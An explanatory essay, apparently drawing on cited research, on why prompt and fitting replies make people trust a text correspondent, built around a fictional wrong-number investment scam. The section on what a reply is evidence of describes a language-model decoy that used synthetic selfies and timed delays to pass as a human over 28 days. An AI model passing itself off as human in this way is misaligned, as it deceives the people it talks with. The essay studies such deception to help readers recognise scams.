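# Why sustained replies make people trust a correspondent, and what can replace them as evidence

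## What does it mean to trust someone because they keep answering?

People who deal with each other only in writing have little to judge each other by except the wording and timing of their messages and whether the answers fit. Responsiveness, which means answering promptly and to the point, repeatedly over time, therefore counts for a good deal. A stranger who writes back within minutes, picks up what the other person said and does the same the next day soon stops seeming like a stranger. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied parts of this for decades, mostly by asking how people tell lies from truths and why they so often fail. The subject gained new practical importance once language models, programs that compose text in answer to text, could keep up a correspondence for days at little cost.

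### A wrong number

Suppose Carol gets a text from an unknown number asking whether she is still coming to dinner tonight. She replies that the sender has the wrong number. The sender apologises, introduces herself as Vivian and wishes Carol a lovely evening. Carol thanks her, Vivian asks where she lives, and by the third day they are writing every morning. When Carol mentions that her dog is due for an operation, Vivian immediately asks whether the dog is old and whether Carol is worried about the anaesthetic. On the evening of the operation, she asks how it went. On the eighth day, Vivian mentions an uncle who taught her to trade cryptocurrency. She asks Carol to install an app and put in $500 so that Vivian can show her how it works.

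Carol is fictional, but her week follows a known pattern. Amy Nofziger of AARP, an American association for older people, describes nearly the same opening, with the dinner, the apology and the kind wish at the end. *Top text scams of 2024* (2025), a bulletin from the US Federal Trade Commission, describes how the polite reply then grows into a friendship, often with romantic undertones, and the new friend claims to be a successful investor. People report losing everything they invested, often tens of thousands of dollars.

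Complete records of such conversations are rare. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, created their own by running decoy accounts on social media and waiting for scammers to make contact. One exchange lasted 28 days. It began with a compliment on the decoy's posts rather than a wrong-number message. Over the first five days, the two exchanged only about a dozen messages, in which a self-described Ukrainian beautician asked "Jason", aged 53, about his work and routine. They then moved to WhatsApp, where the messages became more frequent, with a greeting every morning, photographs, and talk of meals and exercise. Jason said he tried to be in bed by 23:00, and the beautician reported a similar bedtime, around 23:30. The scammer later sent a link to a Bitcoin magazine, then offered lessons, and on day 12 pressed Jason to install a trading app from outside the official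 store. Jason never installed it, and the scammer wrote of being "very worried about you".

Scams of this kind are common. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek, 2025) analyzes 1.35 million reports that British phone users sent to a network operator over four months of 2024. Wrong-number messages were the most common of the twelve types of scam text. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), which draws on scam texts that people posted to Reddit, reports that scams that depend on a reply grew nearly twice as fast as scams that depend on a click. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, victims named text messages more often than any other contact method.

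Building a relationship slowly also seems to work for scammers. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), nearly half of the reports about relationship-based scams involve a loss of money, compared with 11 percent of the FTC's 2024 reports about text scams of every kind. The gap is wide, but the numbers come from different collections, and people who lost money are probably more likely to file a report, so neither number is the chance that a given text succeeds.

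### What a reply is evidence of

Vivian's apology for the wrong number would have suited almost anybody who answered, and a scammer can paste it to a thousand people. But her question about the anaesthetic is a contingent reply, which means its content depends on what the other person has just said, so nobody could have written it in advance.

The apology and the question are both cues. A cue is any observable feature that people use to judge something they cannot observe, such as spelling, a profile photograph or the time an answer takes. A signal is a cue that is informative because it is harder or more expensive to produce for those who lack the quality it indicates. Courtesy is a cue to good will but a poor signal of it, since a swindler can be courteous as easily as a friend can. Whether a week of contingent replies is a better signal depends on how hard or expensive those replies are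 to produce for someone who does not mean them.

It also depends on which quality is in question. Carol would say that she trusts Vivian, as if that were a single belief. It is really at least five:

1. Presence: someone is there now, reading and answering.
2. Humanity: that someone is a human being.
3. Identity: the human being is the person she claims to be.
4. Honesty: that person says what she believes and means Carol well.
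5. Correctness: what she says is true.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. They feel like one thing, perhaps because they occur together in ordinary life.

Replies that respond to what someone has said are excellent evidence of presence. A "good morning" could be sent on a timer, but nobody can respond to a remark about a dog's anaesthetic without having received it. Still, the reply establishes only that something took in the message and composed an answer, and that something may not be a person. Jason was a language model. Spokoyny and colleagues gave their decoys life histories and synthetic selfies. They supplied the local time with each message, because otherwise the model would wish people good morning in the evening, and they delayed its answers by random intervals so that it would not seem too quick. Human reviewers approved delicate steps, such as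 sending a photograph or moving to WhatsApp, but the model carried on the conversation, and a scammer, whose work depends on judging people, spent four weeks on it. This is only one conversation, and the scammer had every reason to hope that Jason was real, though Carol was hoping for something too.

Even if Vivian is human, her name may be invented. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews about how scam compounds divide their labour. One interviewee, a trafficking survivor from Myawaddy, in Myanmar, was assigned the persona of a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry and longed for love. Low-level workers, who make up 87 percent of the compound, make the first contact and build trust, then hand the most valuable victims to senior operators who specialise in getting their money. So the Vivian who asked after the dog and the Vivian who explains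 the app may be two different people.

Knowing her real name wouldn't show whether she is honest either. People get cheated by relatives and accountants whose identity was never in doubt. Much of the compounds' workforce also appears to consist of forced labourers, so the person typing might feel real sympathy for Carol while the operation is trying to empty her account.

Finally, an honest person can still be wrong. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, a study of how reporters rate politicians' statements, notes that on most definitions a false statement is a lie only if the speaker intends to deceive. If Vivian sincerely believed in her uncle's platform and had put her own savings into it, she would pass any test of honesty and still ruin Carol. Fraudulent platforms encourage such sincere belief. Victims see early "small wins", as *Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes, and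 can often withdraw real money. Carol might put in $500 and take out $560, but this would show only that the platform had paid out on a small deposit, not that it would return a larger one.

### The presumption of honesty

Carol need not be foolish to accept these beliefs without checking each one. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people presume others are honest unless something triggers suspicion, a presumption he calls the truth-default. On this account, the thought that a statement might be false usually doesn't occur to people, so they believe it without weighing its credibility. A visible motive for lying can trigger suspicion, and so can a researcher's request to rate someone's honesty. A weak trigger may not be enough, however. *The Brunswik Lens Model* gives a version of the theory in which suspicion that stays below a threshold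 fades and the listener goes back to believing.

A careful scammer can stay under that threshold. Vivian asked for money on the eighth day, which was rather clumsy. Spokoyny and colleagues describe a common approach in which the scammer never asks for money, but talks about investing until the victim asks to join in.

The truth-default is easily confused with truth bias, a related tendency to judge more messages honest than actually are. The truth-default concerns people who have not thought about deception, whereas truth bias also appears in people who have. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, recalls an early experiment in which a warning about possible deceit reduced truth bias but did not remove it. Levine first attributed the bias to lazy thinking but later came to see it as useful, and so changed "bias" to "default" in the theory's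 name.

The argument that believing others is useful has two parts. First, communication could hardly work otherwise. In *When to believe lies*, Levine imagines a world where nobody could take a statement on trust and people got stuck checking everything they were told. Second, most people are honest most of the time, so a person who believes what others say will usually be right.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges to measure how well people detect lies. In a typical experiment, about forty people each judged sixteen strangers, who gave one message apiece, most often lasting under a minute. In nearly all the experiments, half of the messages were lies. Without special aids or training, the judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 percent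 of the truths and 47 percent of the lies. Police officers, judges and others with professional experience of liars did no better than students when both groups judged the same messages. When people who saw equal numbers of truths and lies called a statement truthful, it was truthful only about 54 percent of the time, so their impression of honesty was weak evidence.

The average of 54 percent belongs to the even split, and it moves when the split does. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, gives the rule, which he and Hee Sun Park worked out:

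accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

If half the statements are lies, accuracy is 0.5 × 61 + 0.5 × 47 = 54 percent. If only one in ten is a lie, accuracy rises to 0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 47, or about 60 percent, but someone who believed every statement would be right 90 percent of the time. So when lies are rare, trying to spot them from a speaker's manner produces more mistakes than believing everything.

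This calculation is rough because it assumes that people are equally suspicious everywhere, which Bond and DePaulo doubt. They add that liars who can choose where to lie should prefer settings in which their targets are most trusting. A misdirected dinner invitation provides such a setting. The calculation also counts mistakes without weighing their consequences. Carol gains some pleasant conversation by believing nine honest strangers, but she may lose her savings by believing Vivian. Levine qualifies the advice in the same way, saying that trust is beneficial where most people are honest and being duped does little harm, and that suspicion is beneficial where deception is widespread or seriously harmful.

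In another respect, the 54 percent figure overstates Carol's ability to detect lies, because the judges in these experiments knew that some of the speakers were lying. Levine argues that without that prompt, people's accuracy at detecting lies as they hear them approaches zero. For example, real participants in an experiment almost never suspect a research confederate, an assistant who poses as a fellow participant.

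Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, point to a rival theory in which belief is less automatic. On this theory, people use reliable cues when they have them and otherwise make an educated guess that the speaker is honest, because most speakers are. Both theories predict that Carol believes the first text, but they seem to differ on what would change her mind. If she is making an educated guess, learning that texts like this one are usually scams should make her doubt it, whereas in the truth-default she would first have to consider whether the text might be dishonest.

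Evidence also suggests that people online are not especially gullible. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. This finding probably applies less to Carol, who thinks she is talking about her dog, because participants in such studies know they are there to tell true from false.

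When people are asked to recall a lie they uncovered, they rarely mention how the liar behaved at the time, as Bond and DePaulo note. They mention physical evidence and third parties, and the discovery took days, weeks or even months. Carol has had a week, and everything she knows about Vivian came from Vivian. She could start asking harder questions, but experiments on questioning liars give only mixed support for doing so. We still need to explain why replies produce trust when so much of what Carol came to believe went beyond anything they could show, and what could replace them as evidence now that machines can reply.

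## Does talking with a liar help people catch the lie?

Carol can ask questions, unlike most judges in lie-detection experiments. Most of the judges whose results Bond and DePaulo pooled only watched, heard or read what a stranger had said, so their 54 percent accuracy might understate how well people can detect lies in conversation. A liar who has to keep answering must remember what she has already said and keep inventing details that fit it, so it seems that she should eventually make a mistake.

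The communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon argued in the 1990s that conversation favours the liar. Experiments since then have found only weak evidence that it makes people worse at spotting lies, and little evidence that it makes them better. They also suggest that people believe someone they are talking with slightly more than an onlooker does.

### How a conversation could favour the liar

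Buller and Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory treats a lie as something that develops between two people. The liar watches the listener for signs of doubt, and what the listener does affects what the liar does next. The theory includes an interactivity principle, according to which the way people communicate, and what comes of it, changes systematically with how interactive the exchange is. Burgoon, Buller and Floyd (2001), in *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?*, name four properties that make an exchange interactive:

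- Contingency: what each person says depends on what the other has said.
- Transformation: the two people influence each other through feedback, so the exchange changes as it goes along.
- Participation: both people send and receive messages, instead of one talking while the other listens.
- Synchronicity: the exchange happens in real time, without delays.

A phone call has all four features, while a recorded sales pitch has none. Carol's messages with Vivian have the first three, and they have the fourth, synchronicity, when both women are using their phones at the same time.

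Lying in conversation is hard because the liar has to invent a story while taking turns, following what the other person says and seeming relaxed, with little time to plan. Burgoon and colleagues accept that this may make the liar clumsy at first, but they expect rapport and feedback to make up for it.

Rapport is part of what researchers call mutuality. People who talk to each other fall into a shared rhythm, feel more alike and judge each other more kindly than an outsider would. The rhythm also makes talking easier, so the liar soon sounds normal. The self-described beautician who wrote to the decoy "Jason" did something similar in text by reporting a bedtime close to his. The claim was easy to make and gave the two of them something in common.

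A liar can tell from the listener's reactions which parts of the story need repair. If the listener hesitates or asks the same thing twice, the liar can add a detail or change the subject. Someone who lies in a speech to a silent audience gets much less of this feedback.

Listeners may even help to build the lie. Burgoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which liars let the other person lead the conversation, and that person filled the gaps with plausible explanations. Suppose Carol asks Vivian how she can be free on a Tuesday morning and adds, "Are you retired?" Even if Vivian had no explanation ready, she now has one that Carol finds believable. Carol also has less attention for checking what Vivian says because she is busy keeping up her own side of the conversation.

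### Dialogue against monologue

Burgoon and colleagues tested these ideas on same-sex pairs of students at a large university in the south-western United States. Half the pairs were friends who had known each other for at least six months, and half were strangers. There were apparently 64 pairs, since the results list 32 speakers in each of two formats. In the dialogue format, both people discussed each topic freely. In the monologue format, the speaker went through all the topics while the listener kept silent.

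After a warm-up, each speaker talked about four topics, such as a recent mistake or the most significant person in their life. A coloured number on a card was the speaker's cue to give less than the whole truth, by lying outright, being vague or leaving things out. Half the speakers told the truth on two topics and then deceived on two, and the other half did the reverse. The listeners did not know about these instructions. The researchers had told them that their main goal was to keep the interaction flowing smoothly.

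Afterwards the speaker and the listener separately watched recordings of two of the topics and rated the speaker's performance and, from 0 to 10, how truthful the speaker's answers had been. The researchers measured accuracy as the gap between the speaker's rating and the listener's, so a smaller number means better detection. Because this gap is not a percentage of correct judgments, it cannot be compared with the 54 percent.

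Burgoon and colleagues write that all their hypotheses "received some support", which is fair, but the support was uneven.

| What they predicted | What they found |
|---|---|
| Dialogue creates more mutuality | Friends felt more rapport, similarity and trust in dialogue (5.14 against 4.68 on a seven-point scale). Strangers did so only on the earlier of the two topics they rated. Strangers mirrored each other's posture and gestures more in dialogue, but friends did not. |
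| Speakers are clearer and more fluent in dialogue, and liars improve with time | Listeners rated speakers higher in dialogue (5.26 against 4.80), and liars gained over time, especially among friends. Strangers in dialogue thought their own performance got worse. |
| Speakers are livelier and more pleasant in dialogue, and liars improve with time | Trained coders saw both effects. In the pairs' own ratings, only friends benefited over time, and they did so whether or not they were lying. |
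| Listeners judge lies less accurately in dialogue and get worse with time | The difference between formats fell just short of statistical significance. Dialogue brought no extra decline over time. |

The best evidence for the theory is that lying made people sound worse when they talked alone but made almost no difference in dialogue. When speakers talked alone, listeners rated their truthful answers 5.03 for clarity and fluency and their deceptive answers 4.57. In dialogue, the scores were 5.27 and 5.26.

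The evidence on detection, which matters more to Carol, is weaker. Listeners seemed least accurate when a speaker opened a dialogue with lies, but a pattern this strong would appear by chance about eight times in a hundred (p = .077), and researchers usually require fewer than five. The paper's abstract states without qualification that dialogue made detection less accurate, which this result doesn't justify. The study may have understated any such effect, though, because speakers, by their own ratings, departed less from the truth when they deceived in dialogue. That would have narrowed the gap between speakers' and listeners' ratings and made the listeners look more accurate than they were. Friends were no better than strangers at detecting deceit.

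The ratings also suggest that listeners barely distinguished lies from truths in either format. Speakers rated their truthful answers at 9.6 out of 10 on average and their deceptive ones at 2.4. Listeners' ratings differed from the speakers' by about 2 points on truthful answers and about 5 on deceptive ones. If nearly all of these errors came from underrating the truths and overrating the lies, listeners gave both kinds of answer a little over 7.5 on average.

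### Partners and onlookers

Another way to test the theory is to compare the person in the conversation with somebody who only watches it. Bond and DePaulo found eleven experiments that did this. Partners and onlookers were about equally good at telling lies from truths. But in the five experiments that also allowed a comparison of trust, partners judged the speaker more truthful than onlookers did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Across the wider literature, partners called 65 percent of messages truthful and onlookers about 56 percent, though these figures come from different experiments with different speakers. So taking part in a conversation seems to make people more trusting but no better at detecting lies.

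Brundell (2011), in *Deception and Communication Media*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, found that questioning a speaker affected neither people's accuracy nor their tendency to believe the speaker. Brundell compared fifteen people who had questioned a speaker over a live link with fifteen new people who judged recordings of the same answers, in the same rooms and on the same equipment. On the thesis's accuracy scale, 0 means that a judge cannot tell lies from truths at all. With picture and sound, the live judges averaged 0.01 and the others 0.00. With sound alone, the averages were 0.67 and 0.66. The live judges leaned somewhat more towards belief in both conditions, but with fifteen people in a group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

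Brundell points out that failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none. This caution matters for the finding on trust because the live judges leaned the same way as the partners in Bond and DePaulo's analysis, and such a small study could easily have missed a modest difference. On accuracy, Brundell describes mock interrogations by Hartwig and colleagues whose results are consistent with the thesis. One person asked the questions, another sat silently in the room and a third watched through a one-way mirror. People in the three roles did not differ in accuracy, confidence or readiness to believe. In an experiment by Vrij, Mann and Fisher, however, passive observers did rather better than the interviewers. That result would not reassure Carol, and it would fit interpersonal deception theory.

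In Levine and Park's formula, accuracy depends on the share of statements that are honest. If conversation mattered as much as Buller and Burgoon think, it should change that relationship. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 people, that varied the share of honest speakers. Accuracy rose in a straight line with that share, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, and whether or not they already knew the speaker.

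Burgoon (2015), in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, objected that the formula describes accuracy without explaining it, and that the experiments rested on a faulty idea of interactive deception. Burgoon also maintained that listeners' judgements follow changes in how deceptive a speaker is being. Park and Levine (2015), in *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, answered by analysing Burgoon's own data from live interactions, and found listeners insensitive to deceit. They describe interpersonal deception theory as holding that listeners are sensitive to whether the other person is lying and that interactivity changes how well they judge. Their own view is that listeners are mostly insensitive to lying, whether or not they converse with the speaker.

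On accuracy, the evidence favours Park and Levine. Studies with several designs found little or no difference between people who took part in the conversation and people who watched it, and the 2001 experiment, which was designed to find a difference, did not quite reach significance. Burgoon's side has a better case about how liars behave. In *Interpersonal Deception*, Burgoon, Buller and colleagues (1995) made some interviewers suspicious before they questioned people who were lying or telling the truth. The interviewers' suspicion showed in their behaviour, and the interviewees noticed it and changed their own behaviour. But even if liars constantly adjust, that may not be why people believe them.

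### What asking questions does

In two experiments by Buller's group, people either questioned a speaker or did not, then judged the speaker's honesty. Questioning made the judgements more favourable but no more accurate, a pattern that Levine and McCornack (2001) call the probing effect in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*. The correlation between questioning a speaker and rating the speaker honest was .22 in the 1989 experiment and .57 in the 1991 experiment, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

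The usual explanation, from interpersonal deception theory, was that liars adapt. A question tells the speaker that the listener may be suspicious, so the speaker tries to look honest and succeeds. The experiment in *Interpersonal deception* (Buller, Strzyzewski and Comstock, 1991) supports part of this account. Liars who sensed suspicion hid their nerves and acted more positively, and they did so more when the other person questioned them. Levine and McCornack doubted that these changes were why people believed the speakers. Earlier experiments had recorded nine changes in behaviour after questioning, and they found that six of them, such as more slips of the tongue and longer delays before answering, should have made the speakers look *less* honest.

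Levine and McCornack then removed the adaptation altogether. They had seventeen students fill in a four-item attitude questionnaire, then changed two of each student's answers. They told the students to present the changed answers as their own in an interview and gave them ten minutes to prepare, so each student told two truths and two lies. After every answer, an off-camera interviewer asked the student to say a little more, and the student did.

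From these recordings the researchers chose eight students talking about the same item, four lying and four telling the truth, and made four versions of the tape. The first kept the interviewer's neutral request. In the second they replaced it with a friendly one that began "that sounds reasonable", and in the third with a hostile one, "I don't think you really circled that." In the fourth they cut the request and joined the two halves of the student's answer, so that nobody seemed to have asked anything. Each of 337 people watched one of the four tapes.

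Every viewer saw the students give the same answers with the same expressions. Only what the interviewer seemed to say differed, and the students could not have adapted to questions that the researchers dubbed in later. Viewers still found the students more honest when they heard them being questioned, so adaptation cannot have caused the effect in this experiment. It may add to the effect in a live conversation, where a liar can react.

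The same study counted against the idea that questioning makes people more confident in their judgement and therefore more trusting. Levine and McCornack's remaining explanation was that people use a rule of thumb, roughly that someone who has faced questions has passed a test. They examined this in two more studies. The first, with 136 people, gave ambiguous results, and the second, with 143, was consistent with the explanation, so the cause of the probing effect is less certain than the effect itself.

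Such a rule could mislead Carol. She might ask how long Vivian's uncle has been trading and get a friendly, detailed reply within a minute. She would probably feel that she had looked into the matter, although she would only have one more statement from Vivian. The viewers in the experiment watched someone else ask the questions, and people who ask for themselves may feel this more strongly.

### Questions that honest people and liars answer differently

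Levine attributes the probing effect to mere questioning, but he thinks well-chosen questions can improve accuracy. Much of his evidence comes from a trivia game, which the National Communication Association, an American scholarly society, describes. A participant and a partner answer ten hard questions and can win cash for each right answer. Partway through, the experimenter leaves because of an emergency and leaves the answers in a folder within easy reach. The partner, who secretly works for the researchers, suggests cheating. Some participants agree, and an interviewer later tries to find out which ones.

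Asking "Did you cheat?" doesn't help much, because most people will say no whether they cheated or not. A question is diagnostic when honest and dishonest people tend to answer it differently and the listener can tell which answer is which. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives an example in which an interviewer tells a participant that their partner will be interviewed next and asks what the partner will say. A participant who didn't cheat can easily answer that the partner will say they played fair. One who did cheat has to work out whether the partner is about to confess, which makes a flat denial seem risky. The question works because the partner also knows what happened and the cheat can't control what the partner says.

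A badly chosen question can mislead the listener. If the interviewer asks whether the participant ever thought of opening the folder, an honest person might admit it, while a cheat, who has more to hide, might deny it. A listener who takes the admission as a sign of guilt will then misjudge both of them.

Errors of this kind show up as accuracy well below chance. *Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014) reports six studies in which changing the questions moved accuracy between 32 and 73 percent. In *Deception detection and question effects*, Levine (2023) repeated the test with 81 South Korean university students, who watched interviews in English with American participants. They were right about 30 percent of the time after poor questions and up to 65 percent after good ones. If the students had reversed every judgement after the poor questions, they would have been right about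 70 percent of the time, so even those questions had drawn out informative answers, which the students misread. Levine thinks people judging in a second language may rely more on a speaker's manner and less on the finer points of what the speaker says, so this sample may not show how far good questions can raise accuracy.

Some results are much more impressive but need careful reading. In the study described in The Psychologist, the interviewer identified all the cheats among 33 people, and 136 students who watched the tapes were right 92.7 percent of the time. But there were only four cheats, and all four confessed before the interview ended. Someone who believed all 33 denials without watching anything would have been right about 88 percent of the time. Medical Xpress (2014), a science news site, reports that expert interrogators who could question people as they liked were right in 87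 of 89 interviews. When people without that expertise watched recordings of expert interviews, they were right 79 percent of the time in one set and 94 percent in another. The experts' skill therefore seems to lie mostly in getting revealing answers, which other people could then recognise.

The interviewers in these studies also knew the rules of the game, where the folder was, what a cheat stood to gain and who else had been in the room. Such background knowledge lets listeners notice when an answer conflicts with what they know. *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (Social Science Space, 2015) cites an experiment in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69 percent when the interviews dealt with issues on their own campus.

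Without it, asking cleverer questions may achieve little. Some researchers recommend questions that a liar will not have prepared for, because they think making up an answer takes more effort than remembering one. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, interviewers who asked such questions caught more liars than those who asked predictable ones, but still did no better than chance. They were also no better at recognising people who told the truth. *Cues to Deception and Ability to Detect Lies* (2007) describes an experiment in which 68 police officers watched interviews in three styles and were equally accurate with each. Accusing people mostly produced short denials, which gave the fewest verbal clues.

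Carol could still try to use the principle. Suppose Vivian claims to live in the same town. Carol could write that she will be in the bakery by the station until four, and someone who lives nearby could come or suggest another day. Asking whether Vivian likes the town would be less useful, because anybody could give a pleasant answer. One excuse for not meeting would be weak evidence that Vivian is lying, since honest people are busy too, but a fifth would make it more likely.

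### What carries over to text messages

Most of this research took place face to face or on video. Much of what Burgoon and colleagues measured in 2001, such as posture, gestures and a halting voice, would not reach Carol's phone. Losing these cues may not matter much. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, doubts that behavioural cues help much in judging whether a particular statement is true, and Brundell's live judges did better when they could not see the speaker.

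In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo collected, people who read transcripts told lies from truths about as well as people who heard the speaker, and better than people who watched a silent video. They were also less inclined to believe what they read than people who saw and heard the speaker. Brundell found that judges could detect some lies from transcripts, though typically less well than from recordings with sound. But someone reading a transcript cannot question the speaker.

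Text chat comes closer to Carol's situation. Brundell describes a 2003 experiment in which Burgoon and colleagues compared text chat with face-to-face meetings, a video link and a voice link. Deceivers lost trust only on the voice link. In a later experiment by Burgoon's group, people showed a truth bias in text as well, though it was strongest when they could see the speaker. Both results suggest that the main pattern holds in writing, but a laboratory chat is very different from a week of daily messages about a dog.

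Slower exchanges, which these experiments did not test, make lying easier. Much of the strain that Burgoon and colleagues describe comes from having to answer in real time, and texting removes most of that strain. Vivian can spend ten minutes reading about anaesthetics for old dogs, or ask a colleague what to write, and Carol won't find the delay suspicious. Diagnostic questions probably work less well over text too, since the participants in the trivia game had to answer immediately, with nobody to consult.

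Carol also benefits from having a written record, because she can compare Vivian's messages from the second day with those from the seventh. She has time to think, too, and Levine argues that deliberate thought improves accuracy when the content of a message helps distinguish lies from truth. But she would need a reason to reread the messages, and a friendly exchange about her dog does not give her one.

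## Why do quick and fitting replies feel like a person who cares?

By the end of the week, Carol looks forward to Vivian's messages. The truth-default helps explain why she believed the first text, and the probing effect may explain why asking questions would not have made her warier, but neither explains why she has grown fond of Vivian. Research on conversation suggests that people feel closer when replies come quickly, when they fit what came before, and when the exchange goes on longer. The evidence that these increase liking is stronger than the evidence that they increase trust, and liking and trust do not always go together.

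### The gap between turns

When people talk face to face, the silence between speakers is usually about 200 milliseconds. People need about three times as long to name an object. To answer so quickly, a listener has to prepare a reply while the other person is still speaking, and predict what that person will say and when they will stop.

Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*, tested whether these gaps are related to how close people feel. They put 66 Dartmouth College students into six same-gender groups of eleven and arranged for each student to talk for ten minutes with everyone else in the group. Eight sessions fell through, leaving 322 conversations, mostly between strangers. After each one, both students rated how much they had enjoyed it, then watched a recording and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt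 at each moment.

Students felt more connected, and enjoyed themselves more, in conversations with shorter gaps between turns. They felt close to partners who answered quickly, and their own speed mattered less. Some students were quick with everybody, and their partners generally enjoyed talking to them more. When 22 of the students came back with three close friends each, the moments with shorter gaps again felt more connected.

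Short gaps might accompany a good conversation without making it seem better, since two people who both love climbing will answer each other quickly and also have a good time. To test the effect of the gaps alone, the researchers took clips of about 23 seconds from six of the conversations and changed only the silences. Each clip had a fast version with gaps averaging 56 milliseconds, an unaltered one with 279 and a slow one with 557. Then 450 online workers listened to one version of each clip and judged how much the speakers had enjoyed talking and how connected they had felt. The conversations seemed friendlier with shorter gaps. Longer gaps lowered the ratings of enjoyment, but the drop in connection was too small to rule out chance. The listeners were judging other people's conversations, and the researchers didn't ask them whether they would trust either speaker.

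Templeton and colleagues call such quick answers an "honest signal" of connection, because gaps under 250 milliseconds leave no time for conscious control. In PsyPost's *How fast you respond to someone during conversation is a signal* (2022), Templeton explains that people can respond so fast only by understanding the other person's perspective and anticipating what they will say next. A bored listener probably couldn't do this just by trying to seem interested. A short gap is therefore a good signal of attention, but it is much less clear that it signals good will, since a swindler who listens closely can also anticipate people. Templeton and colleagues also point out that in an argument, people may jump in quickly because they are not listening.

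The argument doesn't apply to text because it depends on the speaker having no time to choose. If Vivian answers after forty seconds, she has taken 160 times as long as the 250-millisecond limit, which is enough time to read the message, think about it and decide when to press send. She can reply sooner to seem keen or later to seem busy, and anyone who runs a program can set the delay, as Spokoyny and colleagues did for Jason. A quick text therefore supports only the first of Carol's five beliefs, presence.

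The effect of a pause also depends on how well the speakers know each other. Templeton, Chang and colleagues examined silences of more than two seconds in 261 conversations between strangers and 65 between friends (*Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, 2023). Strangers felt less connected as they entered a long silence, while friends felt more connected. Friends also had more of these silences and were more likely to laugh during them.

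The timing of a reply seems to matter in writing too. *Online Pauses and Silence* describes a 1995 experiment in which Joseph Walther and Lisa Tidwell found that delaying an email reply by a day changed how much liking it conveyed, and that the effect depended on whether the message was social or about a task. Their explanation for why a slow reply can seem more intimate was that people who are comfortable with each other don't need to answer quickly, and *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations* (Lew and Walther, 2022) repeats it.

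A delay can even improve people's impression of a chatbot. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and a chatbot that started its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited 2 seconds found the answers less thoughtful and less useful than the others did. Participants often thought the chatbot was deliberating during the delay, though a long delay sometimes frustrated them or made them doubt the system. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), users of an emotionally supportive chatbot felt it was pausing to think about them and understand what they needed.

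*Beyond Words* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which chatbots that waited before replying seemed more human than ones that answered almost instantly. The participants knew they were talking to a program, so these results may not apply to someone like Carol, who has never considered that her correspondent might be one. Tsiakas and Schneegass, of TU Delft, call the research on chatbots' reply speed inconclusive, perhaps because users often lack the context to interpret a delay. But if a quick reply can suggest eagerness and a slow one thought, a sender who controls the timing can choose which impression to give.

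### Replies that fit

In the 1980s, the communication researcher Sheizaf Rafaeli defined interactivity by how messages relate to one another. As Lew and Walther explain it, a conversation is more interactive the more its later messages refer to earlier ones or get their meaning from them. A question followed by its answer is not enough. Suppose Carol mentions on Monday that her dog is called Biscuit and on Wednesday that she lives up two flights of stairs. If Vivian asks on the night of the operation who will carry Biscuit up, her question makes sense only because of several earlier messages. Sundar, Bellur and colleagues, in *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human-Computer Interaction*, describe this kind of conversation as a threaded loop of messages that depend on each other. Rafaeli and Fay Sudweeks, in *Networked interactivity*, thought such exchanges had a "social, binding force".

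Psychologists who study close relationships use the term perceived partner responsiveness for the feeling that another person understands you, values your point of view and cares about you. People may have this feeling whether or not the partner really cares. *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask* (Huang, Yeomans and colleagues, 2017) traces this three-part definition to a model of intimacy by Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver. In later work by Reis and Brian Patrick, understanding often has to come first. They found that people liked an affirming partner more if the partner had also understood them accurately. This makes sense, because praise means little from someone who misunderstands you.

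This helps explain why Vivian's question about the anaesthetic would affect Carol more than a compliment. Carol can see immediately whether a reply fits what she said, so a fitting reply demonstrates understanding. She has to infer care, and she probably does so because people who remember details about her dog have usually been fond of her.

Huang and colleagues tested how much questions contribute to this. In their first experiment, 398 people chatted by text in pairs for fifteen minutes without seeing each other. One person in each pair had secret instructions to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. Partners liked the people who asked many questions better than those who asked few (5.79 against 5.31 on a scale up to 7), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Independent readers also rated the people who asked many questions as more responsive, and this difference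 statistically accounted for part of the effect on liking. The questioners did not expect to be better liked. A second experiment, with 338 people online, found a smaller difference in the same direction.

The kind of question people ask seems to matter. Huang and colleagues found that follow-up questions, which invite someone to expand on what they have just said, had the strongest link with liking. Some of their evidence came from speed dates, where people who asked more follow-up questions got more second dates. *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior* reanalyses the speed-dating data and reaches different conclusions, which Huang and colleagues dispute. The two chat experiments are better evidence that questions cause liking, because the researchers decided at random who would ask more. After an independent audit, the journal published *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"*, which fixes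 minor reporting errors and leaves the conclusions unchanged.

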